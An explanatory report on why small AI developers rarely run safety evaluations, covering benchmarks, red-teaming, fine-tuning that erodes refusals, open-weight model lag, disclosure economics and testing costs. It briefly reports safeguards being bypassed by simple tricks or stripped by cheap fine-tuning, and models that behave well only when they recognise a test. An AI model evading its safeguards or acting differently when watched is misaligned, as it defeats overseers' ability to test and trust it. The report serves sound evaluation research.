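# The gap in AI safety evaluation between large and small developers, and what shared benchmarks can do about it

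## What safety evaluation is and who can do it

A safety evaluation is a systematic test of whether an AI model can do harmful things, or tends to do them. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic run many of these tests before they release a model. They usually report some of the results in a system card (or "model card"), a public document that describes the model and its test results. These cards typically cover whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it lies or does things nobody asked it to do.

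A small developer might be a company of twenty people that sells software to insurers and wants a chatbot. It starts from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. Using a single rented graphics processor, an engineer fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further on the company's own material, perhaps fifteen thousand questions with good answers. The chatbot gets better at insurance and the company releases it. Nobody has checked whether it still refuses to help with insurance fraud or more harmful requests. The company publishes no system card, so a customer cannot tell whether it ran no safety tests or ran them and got poor results.

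For testing purposes, a small developer is an organisation that trains, modifies or builds on AI models without a dedicated safety-evaluation team. Headcount is only a rough guide, because a bank with fifty thousand employees may have no such team.

### The main kinds of test

The easiest test to run is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. SORRY-Bench, for instance, consists of 440 requests that a safe model should turn down, ten in each of 44 categories that range from hate speech and terrorism to unqualified medical advice. A judge model, an AI model that grades another model's answers, marks each answer as a refusal or as real help, and the score is the share of requests the model fulfilled. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran all their SORRY-Bench experiments on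 one type of data-centre processor that anyone can rent. A tester also needs an engineer, the ability to send the model text, and a harness, the software that feeds benchmark tasks to a model, records the answers and computes the score.

Benchmark scores can mislead. If test items turn up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the score rises without a matching gain in ability. Some benchmark makers therefore keep a held-out test set, whose items they keep secret so that nobody can train on them. Scores can also mislead when a test has low construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures. Some institutions go beyond a list of tasks and run a testbed, a shared environment with the software and computing power for testing models. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes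 government efforts at shared infrastructure in Britain and the United States as still at an early stage.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave, changing their approach as they learn what works. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and reports that simple tricks got past its safeguards in most of the simulated attempts. Anthropic, which published the paper, competes with Zhipu, so the finding deserves some caution. Red-teamers can start with ordinary user access and modest equipment. It is harder to find good attackers and, for a subject like biology, specialists who can tell a dangerous answer from confident nonsense.

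Specialists matter even more in a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated company network named "The Last Ones", in which a model has to complete a 32-step attack across about twenty machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to do this. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI gave most models ten attempts each. One attempt with a leading closed model cost about $85 in computing, so the price of computing is not the main obstacle. Specialists have to build the network and interpret what happens in it. AISI could not tell from the runs alone whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain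 a long task.

Such tests also depend on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance so that the test does not understate what it can do. AISI did no special elicitation on the open-weight models it tested and thinks its results for them are probably slightly low for that reason. Testing a closed model may also require a version that does not simply refuse, which only the developer can supply.

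In a human trial, researchers measure what people manage to do with a model's help. They might give half the volunteers a chatbot and the other half only a search engine, set everyone the same laboratory task, and compare how far each group gets. This requires recruitment, ethical review, a lot of time and, for biology, a suitable laboratory. Studies that involve people are rare. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count from December 2023 in which fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people and models interact.

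Testers usually look for deception by staging a situation in which lying would help the model and watching what it does. But the model may behave well only because it recognises the test. Evaluators raise this concern in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, which also quotes Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that his field is losing the ability to test models that believe nobody is watching. Large laboratories have not solved this problem either.

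### Three gaps that people run together

Talk of "the evaluation gap" usually mixes up a lack of knowledge, a lack of access and a lack of visibility.

The problem for small developers is a lack of knowledge. Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers who fine-tune a model are probably unaware that they have made it less safe. They did not survey developers, so this is an expert guess, but it is plausible because fine-tuning looks so harmless.

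Outside evaluators often know how to test a model but don't get access to it for long enough. Evaluation is usually called first-party when the model's own developer does it and third-party when someone independent of the developer does. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, is a third party. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, it agreed to give SecureBio five business days. SecureBio got four, according to a disclosure that NPR examined, and cut its tests down to fit. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Anthropic has since agreed to give evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture access similar to its employees', though Accenture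 also has a separate business arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to companies.

Buyers and regulators cannot see what any developer, large or small, found in its safety evaluations. This is an information asymmetry, in which one party knows something relevant that another cannot observe. System cards only partly reduce it, because developers often give little detail on how they got their results.

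These problems call for different remedies. A free benchmark with clear instructions can show a twenty-person company how to test its chatbot, but it doesn't lengthen SecureBio's four days. Giving SecureBio more days wouldn't help the insurer who bought the chatbot learn anything about it. The three problems also don't all get worse as developers get smaller. Anyone can test an open-weight model after release without asking permission, so an outsider may be able to examine a small company's published weights more thoroughly than a large laboratory's flagship model.

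### Which tests a small developer can run

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that somebody else built. The paper estimates that there are at least thousands of them, including individuals, academics, start-ups and multinational corporations. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, and many of these seem to be modified versions of others. Some small developers fall outside this definition because they train models from scratch or build products on a closed model without changing it. The tests a developer can run depend largely on what it controls.

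| Small actor | Tests within its reach | What it inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory training its own model | All kinds in principle, at every stage of training; often no specialists for dangerous capabilities or human trials | No safeguards, unless it trained on another model's outputs |
| Company fine-tuning open weights | Benchmarks and red-teaming on the exact model it ships | Refusal training, possibly weakened; test results for the unmodified model |
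| Company building on another firm's model through an interface | Benchmarks and red-teaming of the finished product, within the provider's terms | Refusal training, plus the provider's monitoring and filters; the provider's test results |
| Academic or non-profit group | Any kind on open-weight models, given staff and money; on closed models, what the developer permits | Nothing to ship, but depends on developers for access |

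The company that works through an interface is in some ways the best protected of the four. Its provider can watch for misuse, block dangerous answers with separate filters, ban users and fix weaknesses after release. AISI points out that developers permanently give up all of these options once they publish the weights. But the company with open weights can look inside its model. Williams and colleagues suggest that this may make it better able to find the risks it has introduced than a company that fine-tunes through an interface.

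Inherited test results are worth less than they seem, partly because small developers often cannot find out what they have inherited. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Safety sections often gave a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no account of how it was tested or which attacks defeated its safeguards. Developers also rarely disclosed in any standard form whether they had trained on another model's outputs, so even a model that a laboratory builds itself on borrowed data can inherit behaviours from a system the laboratory knows little about. The chain of inheritance can also be long. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) studies publicly documented fine-tuned models, including some whose makers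 deliberately removed the refusals, and notes that organisations decide whether to reuse such models without the supplier's full recipe.

### Why fine-tuning can undo safety training

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned nearly everything else, and this training is shallow. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) gathers several explanations from earlier research. Safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer, and it depends on a small share of the model's parameters. When a model is trained further, it also tends to revert towards what it learned from the much larger amount of text it saw earlier.

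A model usually goes on to refuse if it opens with an apology and to help if it opens with "Sure". Training it on fifteen thousand insurance answers, all helpful from the first word, pushes it towards a helpful opening whatever the question.

Fraser and colleagues measured the effect on two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each model on two public collections of everyday questions and answers, using versions of about 14,600 pairs each without safety-related questions. They repeated every run five times with different random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers that make training runs differ slightly, and scored the results on SORRY-Bench. Harmful answers rose substantially in every case. The largest difference between seeds was for a Llama model that fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, so a company that tests once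 may get an unusually favorable result.

They then fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, which did far less damage. This suggests that the new material causes more of the harm than the fine-tuning process itself. That is awkward for small developers, because they fine-tune to add new material.

These experiments used small models and English prompts. But Fraser and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface. In another experiment they cite, fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics problems weakened the safeguards of a version of Llama 2. Someone who sets out to remove the safeguards can weaken them much further. Cheap training on harmful examples cut the rate at which Llama 2 models refused a set of unsafe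 instructions from 100% to about 1%.

A model's safety can also change when its weights do not. Many companies connect a model to a store of their own documents, which it consults before answering. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites earlier research in which this technique, retrieval-augmented generation, changed how safely models behaved. So a company that has never fine-tuned a model still has reason to test the finished product.

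### How far behind open-weight models are

Small developers' models are mostly weaker than the leading closed ones. Whether that is a good reason not to test them for serious dangers depends on how much weaker they are. For anyone working with open weights, the best open-weight model is the natural upper reference point for capability.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag of open-weight models by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Closed-model developers may have had equally good models in private before releasing them, so the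 true lag could be longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a different index and put the average lag from January to May 2026 at four months.

The lag is somewhat longer for hacking. AISI measured it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October. The gap may be wider on the hardest tasks. The Decoder reported that the earlier Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on writing software exploits when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested it. The lag could also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, relays an estimate of up to nine months for Chinese models,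 as export controls tighten and American laboratories make their models harder to copy.

Even a nine-month lag is short, and a model that can help with an attack is no less dangerous because a stronger one exists. If a laboratory finds in January that its new model needs close guarding, an open-weight model of similar ability will probably be available within the year, and users will be able to remove its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, includes a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Safeguards can also lag behind those of other models. CAISI judged the previous version, GLM-5.2, about equal in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, but found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used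 for comparison.

The argument from weakness does hold for many products. The insurance chatbot probably runs on something far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a full biological-weapons evaluation of it would waste effort. A refusal benchmark and some red-teaming would suit it better. But that judgement will not hold indefinitely. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

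Governments test only some models. AISI and CAISI examine leading open-weight models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary review of cyber risk covered certain closed models and, so far, no open ones. Open-weight models also have far too many fine-tuned versions for any institute to follow, so most of the testing of those versions falls to the companies that make them.

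## What economic theory predicts when safety cannot be seen

A company that fine-tunes a model has to pay for any testing itself, and it usually wants something in return, mostly customers who will pay more for a safe model. Customers will only do that if they can tell which models are safe. Economists have studied this kind of problem since Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked why a nearly new car sells for so much less than a new one. He answered that an owner soon learns whether a car is a lemon, American slang for a bad one, but a buyer can't tell. Good and bad used cars therefore sell at the same price, and the owners of good ones tend to keep them.

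### How unsafe models can drive out safe ones

Suppose that half the chatbots on sale to insurers are safe and half are not. A safe chatbot is worth $10 to each insurer and costs its developer $8 per insurer to supply. An unsafe one is worth $4 and costs $3. Insurers who can't tell them apart will pay the average value, $7. At that price, developers of safe chatbots lose $1 on every sale, so they leave the market. Insurers realise that only unsafe chatbots are left, and the price drops to $4, which still earns the unsafe developers $1 per sale. An insurer and the developer of a safe chatbot would both gain from a sale at $9, but it doesn't happen because the insurer can't tell that the chatbot is safe.

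Safe chatbots could survive if they made up at least two-thirds of the market, because the average value would then be $8 or more. That share wouldn't last if developers could choose what to build, because at a price of $8 a developer breaks even on a safe chatbot and makes $5 per customer on an unsafe one. In a market of 100 equally large developers, one that switches from unsafe to safe raises the average value by six cents. All 100 receive the higher price, but only the developer that switched has higher costs, of $5 per customer. Akerlof writes that the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers rather than to the seller who supplied it.

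Akerlof's own model has a bleaker result, in which no cars sell at any price. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At a price *p*, owners offer only the cars worth less than *p* to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values that at 3*p*/4, which is less than the price, so buyers refuse even though every car is worth more to them than to its owner.

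Akerlof also lists remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A brand name helps because disappointed customers can punish the firm by buying less from it later. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, shows that a guarantee can substitute for proof when quality is hard to check but failure is easy to see, as when a car breaks down. Guarantees may work less well for AI, because customers may never notice some failures, such as advice that helps a fraudster. Brand names and guarantees also probably favour large AI developers. A twenty-person company has no famous name to lose, and it might go bankrupt before it could pay a serious claim. Akerlof warned that private institutions of this kind can concentrate power.

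### What a cheaper test changes

Now suppose that developers can buy a test that proves a chatbot safe. With proof, a safe chatbot sells for $10 and earns a profit of $2 per customer, before subtracting the price of the test. Without proof, customers assume the chatbot is unsafe and pay only $4, so a developer that doesn't test will build an unsafe one and earn $1 per customer. Building and testing a safe chatbot therefore earns an extra $1 per customer, while the price of the test is the same for any number of customers. A $40,000 test is worth buying only for developers with more than 40,000 customers, but lowering the price to $2,000 makes it worth buying for any developer with more than 2,000.

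A developer with 5,000 customers would lose $30,000 if it built the safe chatbot and bought the expensive test, but would make $5,000 from the unsafe one. With the cheap test, it would make $8,000 from the safe chatbot, so it switches to that one, although its staff care about safety as much as before. The basic economic argument for shared benchmarks is that small developers who can use a ready-made set of tasks and a harness don't each have to design a test, so more of them will find it worth being safe.

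The figures are invented, and real tests range from nearly free to very expensive. The argument also depends on several assumptions:

- Customers understand the result, believe it and choose accordingly.
- The test never passes an unsafe chatbot or fails a safe one.
- A small developer can make its chatbot safe for the same $8 per customer as a large one.
- Developers collect the full value of safety in the price.
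- The harm from an unsafe chatbot falls on the customer who bought it.

The last of these is the hardest to accept. If a chatbot helps someone defraud a third party, the insurer that bought the chatbot may lose nothing. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, almost all the victims are strangers to both buyer and seller. The $6 difference in value includes only what customers would pay to protect themselves. A cheap test can't create demand for protecting other people, so theory gives much weaker support to voluntary testing for those dangers, and someone would have to require the tests or pay for them.

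A test that is cheap for honest developers is useful only if it is also expensive to fool. An unsafe chatbot costs $5 less per customer to supply than a safe one. If its developer can cheat the test for less than $5 per customer, cheating is more profitable than making the chatbot safe. Customers will then eventually stop paying $10 for a chatbot that has passed.

### What customers can conclude from silence

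Developers also choose whether to publish what they find. Grossman's example of a seller of boxed apples shows why they might publish even bad results. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples and know that the seller has counted them. The law stops the seller from lying, but not from keeping quiet. If the seller claims "at least six", buyers should assume exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. This result holds even for a monopolist whom buyers will never meet again.

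Economists call this unravelling, because silent sellers disclose in turn, starting with the best. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and none has published. Customers assume each developer scores 50, the average, so the developer with 90 publishes. The average of the remaining four is 40, which gives the developers with 70 and 50 a reason to publish. The average of the last two is 20, so the developer with 30 publishes as well. Customers can then work out that the last developer scored 10.

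Grossman assumes that proof is free, that sellers can't lie and that buyers know the seller has the information. If all this were true of the AI market, nobody would need to force developers to publish. Free proof is an especially poor assumption for small developers. *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) was among the first papers to study what happens when proof isn't free.

Suppose safety scores range evenly from 0 to 100, each point adds $1 to the price, and every developer knows its own score. If proof costs $10 per customer, a developer with a score of 20 gains nothing by publishing it. It would collect $20 and spend $10 on proof, leaving the same $10 that customers would pay if it stayed silent and they assumed its score was somewhere between 0 and 20. Only developers that score above 20 therefore publish. The cut-off in this example is always twice the cost of proof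 per customer, so once that cost reaches $50, nobody publishes and customers learn nothing from a developer's silence.

A test costs less per customer for a larger developer. For a developer with 1,000 customers, a $40,000 test costs $40 per customer, so its silence is consistent with any score up to 80. A $2,000 test costs $2 per customer and lowers that cut-off to 4. For a developer with 100,000 customers, the cut-off is below 1 even with the $40,000 test. These figures assume that customers know each developer's size and judge it against others of similar size. Silence is therefore already a bad sign from a large developer, but it becomes one from a small developer only as tests get cheaper.

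Small developers may also be silent because they don't know the answer, like the company that never tested its insurance chatbot. Suppose publishing is free but customers believe that only half of developers have run the test. Untested developers would score 50 on average, and customers can't distinguish them from developers that are withholding poor results. By the same kind of calculation, developers with scores below about 41 will stay silent. If customers believe that nine in ten have run the test, the cut-off falls to about 24. When a benchmark is widely used, customers are therefore less likely to assume that a silent developer hasn't run it, even when that is true.

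Jovanovic found that firms disclose more than is best for society, and he saw no case for making disclosure compulsory. Suppose two existing chatbots have safety scores of 80 and 20, and customers who can't tell them apart pay $50 for either. If the developer of the safer chatbot spends $10 per customer to prove its score, it can charge $80 and gain $20. The other developer's price falls to $20, so it loses $30. Customers still pay $100 in total for the same two chatbots, so the $10 has only shifted money from one developer to the other.

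Jovanovic urges caution about his result, which seems to depend on special features of his model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality. The result also applies poorly to safety testing when test results change which chatbots developers build, as in the market with the $10 and $4 chatbots, or when testing protects people other than the buyer and seller. If neither is true, extra testing may well waste money.

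Cheaper evidence can also backfire when developers choose what evidence to collect. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) study a sender who chooses how to gather evidence for a receiver and can then pay a third party to certify it. They find that the receiver is better off if certification costs something. As the cost of gathering evidence approaches zero, the outcome approaches the worst one possible when evidence is free to gather. A shared benchmark limits the choice of evidence because every developer runs the same tasks, but developers can still choose which of several benchmarks to report. Lower costs are probably least likely to backfire when customers expect a standard set of tests.

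Legal liability can also change what silence implies. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model firms that risk being sued for hiding unfavourable information. This risk leads firms to reveal bad news, which makes silence more reassuring. Firms then announce less good news, because they have less reason to pay to prove it. Marinovic and Varas think a stricter legal environment may still be an efficient way to get information to investors. If AI developers faced similar liability, a missing safety score might be a mildly good sign, provided they had run the test.

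### Why nobody wants to pay for the benchmark

Somebody has to build the $2,000 test. Suppose building it costs $500,000 and there are a thousand developers with 5,000 customers each. The test would let each developer earn $8,000 instead of $5,000, a combined gain of $3 million. But no single developer will spend $500,000 to gain $3,000, and each would rather download a test that somebody else has built.

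Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to keep out people who haven't paid. An open benchmark nearly meets both conditions. Specialists need a long time to write good test items, but anyone can copy them in seconds. A fee of $500 per developer would cover the cost here, but a benchmark maker can't easily collect it once the items are public. The maker could charge for access to a held-out test set, but that would add the same amount back to each developer's cost of proving safety.

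Benchmarks also become less useful over time, unlike most textbook public goods. Contamination becomes more likely each time someone posts the items online. The maker has to keep writing new items, so a single grant is unlikely to be enough.

Large developers could easily afford to fund shared benchmarks, but their incentives are mixed. If a safety test costs $40,000, a company with 100,000 customers can prove its safety while most of its smaller rivals can't, and it would lose that advantage by funding a cheap test for everybody. But a scandal at a small company could hurt demand for all AI products, and large developers may hope that shared tests will ward off stricter laws. Those that pay may also get to choose what the benchmark covers. Theory therefore suggests that too few shared benchmarks will appear without money from governments, charities or an industry-wide levy, and that it matters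 who controls the money.

### What happens to the things nobody measures

Rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure draws effort away from the parts that are not, a problem Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in 1991 as the multitask problem. For example, an engineer with 100 hours to spend on safety could work on the refusal score that customers see, or on how the chatbot behaves in long conversations, which no benchmark covers. Before anyone published scores, she might have split her time evenly. Once customers start paying for higher refusal scores, her manager will want her to spend more of those hours on refusals. The score rises, but the chatbot may become less safe overall.

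The problem is serious only if the two kinds of work compete for time. If the same training improves both refusals and long conversations, rewarding one also helps the other. The problem is also less serious for a developer that was doing no safety work before, because it has no unmeasured work to cut. Many small developers are in this position, so a narrow benchmark may help them more than it helps a large laboratory with a broad safety programme. A weaker reward for the score can sometimes work better than a strong one.

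Customers face a related difficulty, because a bad system may have a good score. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in an artificial market. In the study, 330 people each made 30 decisions about possible skin cancers, loan applications and suspicious hotel reviews. For every decision, they could rely on their own judgement or pick one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, about 15%. In some groups, participants saw an accuracy label for each system but not the quality of the data behind it, and a third of the lemons had a high accuracy label.

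That label is less informative when more systems are lemons. When three systems in ten are lemons, a system with a high label has an 88% probability of being good. The probability falls to 67% when six in ten are lemons, and to 25% when nine in ten are. If every lemon earned a high label, customers would learn nothing from it. So a benchmark becomes less informative if many more bad developers enter the market or learn to pass it, even if the test items stay the same.

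Erlei and colleagues found that even an imperfect label helped participants avoid lemons. Participants earned clearly more with the label when three or six systems in ten were lemons, though the gain was much smaller when nine were. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. But labels didn't make people use AI more. Another group saw both accuracy and data quality, so they could identify the one good system in ten with certainty. They still handed over only about 58% of decisions and earned roughly 20% less than they could have. This weakens the assumption that customers act on test results. The experiment had fixed prices and no real sellers, so it can't show whether good developers would leave such a market. It also concerned accuracy rather than safety.

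### When information makes a race more dangerous

In the theory covered so far, more information has mostly helped, but in models of technology races it can do harm under some conditions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

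The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing to a rival. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table gives the probability of disaster under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. "Fierce" means an enmity of 1 with *µ* = 2, and "milder" means an enmity of 0.5 with *µ* = 0.5. In the milder case, cutting corners also helps a team more relative to skill.

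| Race | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, fierce | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, milder | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, fierce | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These percentages are useful for comparing conditions, not as forecasts. Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the team in second place. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.25, its safety level can be no higher than 0.25, since the runner-up would otherwise cut its own precautions and overtake it. Two teams that discover they are equally capable will take almost no precautions. In the milder race, though, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, because a team that can see it is well ahead has less to fear.

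Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, make the model more realistic by adding luck, so that the team that is ahead usually wins but not always. A parameter called decisiveness, *m*, sets how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. They find that public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, the switch comes at *m* = 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 on a scale where safety runs from 0 to 1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Below it, discovering a large gap reduces risk by more than discovering a close race increases it.

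They illustrate both effects with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviets had four, so better information might have slowed the race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, showed the Americans that they were behind in a close contest, and they sped up their own satellite programme. They chose these examples to fit the model, so the examples count for little as tests of it.

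In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rivalry between states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader won't use a risky technology until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a case where the loser's carelessness, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each side then gets less benefit from its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them. With maximum enmity, equal influence on the overall risk and no information about capabilities, this can halve safety.

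All these results concern information about capability. A rival learns very little about who is ahead from a benchmark that measures how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests. Such a benchmark may even help make a race less intense. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than competition would allow, and such an agreement is easier to keep if each side can check on the other. The benchmark could also make a race worse, because a laboratory that sees a rival taking fewer precautions may decide to do the same.

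Dangerous-capability evaluations are different because they measure capability, and in the race models disclosing capability can increase risk. A report that a model completed AISI's simulated attack alerts the public to a danger, but it also shows competitors how far the model's developer has got. If two laboratories are close and a small lead is decisive, publishing the details could make both of them less careful. They could instead give those details to a government institute and publish only what they have done to limit the danger, though customers and outside researchers would then know less.

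The race models also assume that a few rivals are competing for an enormous prize, so they fit the leading laboratories much better than a company selling chatbots to insurers. Such a company gains little from learning that a competitor's chatbot refuses 90% of harmful requests, though the result may give it a reason to improve its own.

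## What safety evaluation costs

Automated tests cost anywhere from less than a dollar to more than $10,000 per model, depending mostly on which model the tester runs and how long the model works on each task. Paying people to set up the test and interpret the results costs extra, and for the most serious dangers this probably costs more than the computing. The $2,000 and $40,000 test prices in the economic examples were made up.

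### What one run costs

Companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists September 2025 prices of 40 cents per million output tokens for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and $75 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. A refusal benchmark such as SORRY-Bench is cheap because the model answers each request only once. If its 440 answers averaged 500 tokens each, they would cost about 9 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash or $16.50 with Claude Opus 4.1, and a judge model to grade them might add a few dollars.

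Agents cost much more to evaluate. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. It runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and memory and controls when it tries again. A single task can take dozens of steps, and the model usually has to process its earlier work again at each one, so costs rise quickly. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by agents, using nine models and nine benchmarks. The average was less than $2 per attempt, but the expensive models cost far more.

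In April 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on evaluation methods, collected published prices for running benchmarks in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. The table shows some of them, each for running one model or agent through a whole benchmark once.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Cheapest run | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | $0.31 | $180 |
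| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 faults in real software | $4 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Carries out 300 tasks on websites | $5 | $1,610 |
| GAIA | Answers 165 questions that need research | $7.80 | $2,829 |
| HELM (2022 prices) | Answers questions of 42 kinds, without tools | $85 | $10,926 |

The highest price for GAIA doesn't account for the discounts that providers give for text they have recently processed. Paying more doesn't reliably produce a better result. On Online Mind2Web, one agent completed 40% of the tasks for $1,577, while another completed 42% for $171.

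PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs even more. With OpenAI's o1 model, the attempts cost about $8,000 and grading them with a judge model cost $1,320. The EvalEval compilation puts a full evaluation at about $9,500. Because many groups couldn't afford that, OpenAI built a version that skips running the code and costs about $4,200.

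These runs are still expensive with newer models. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives prices from June 2026 for five agent benchmarks. One pass through all five cost about $2,700 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, $3,100 with GPT-5.5 and $5,700 with the model listed as Claude 5.

Nearly all of these benchmarks measure capability in ordinary work such as programming, so their costs are only a rough guide to the cost of safety tests. They are probably a decent guide for dangerous-capability evaluations, which also run agents on long tasks. For example, ten attempts at AISI's simulated network attack would cost about $850 with a leading closed model.

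A single run can also give a misleading result. On TAU-bench, an agent's success rate dropped from 60% on one attempt to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight of eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 60% chance of success, the second figure would have been below 2%, so the agent was reliable on some tasks and inconsistent on others. Inconsistency matters for safety because a model that refuses a request today may comply with it tomorrow.

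According to the EvalEval compilation, running the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times instead of once would raise its cost from $40,000 to roughly $320,000 for nine models. A developer testing one model would pay about $36,000 for eight runs if the model were average in price, and far less if it were cheap.

### Why some benchmarks shrink better than others

Testers can often save money by using fewer questions. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, reanalysed results from HELM, a broad Stanford benchmark that uses about 65,000 questions for its main ranking. They got nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing. Their procedure tests a new model on a small sample of questions and adds more questions only if the model seems to belong near the top.

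Such large cuts work because sampling error shrinks slowly as a test grows. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that gets half of them right, that is 0.2 percentage points with 65,000 questions and 2 points with 650. Making the test a hundred times smaller makes the error only ten times larger, and a standard error of 2 points will rarely change the order of two models 10 points apart.

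Running a benchmark with fewer questions will often change the order of two models that are close. Perlitz and colleagues found that neighbours in the HELM ranking often swapped places even with every question included, so the benchmark couldn't reliably identify the best model. They also warn against saving money by dropping whole topics, because this changed the ranking much more than dropping questions within each topic.

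Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50, which is too few to cut a hundredfold and already gives scores a standard error of about 7 points. An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, so a small subset of tasks that works for one scaffold may not work for another.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tried keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. A task that nearly every agent passes or fails does little to separate good agents from bad ones. In the theory behind this rule, the information a task provides is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the chance that an agent solves it. This product is 0.25 when the chance is one in two and 0.09 when it is one in ten.

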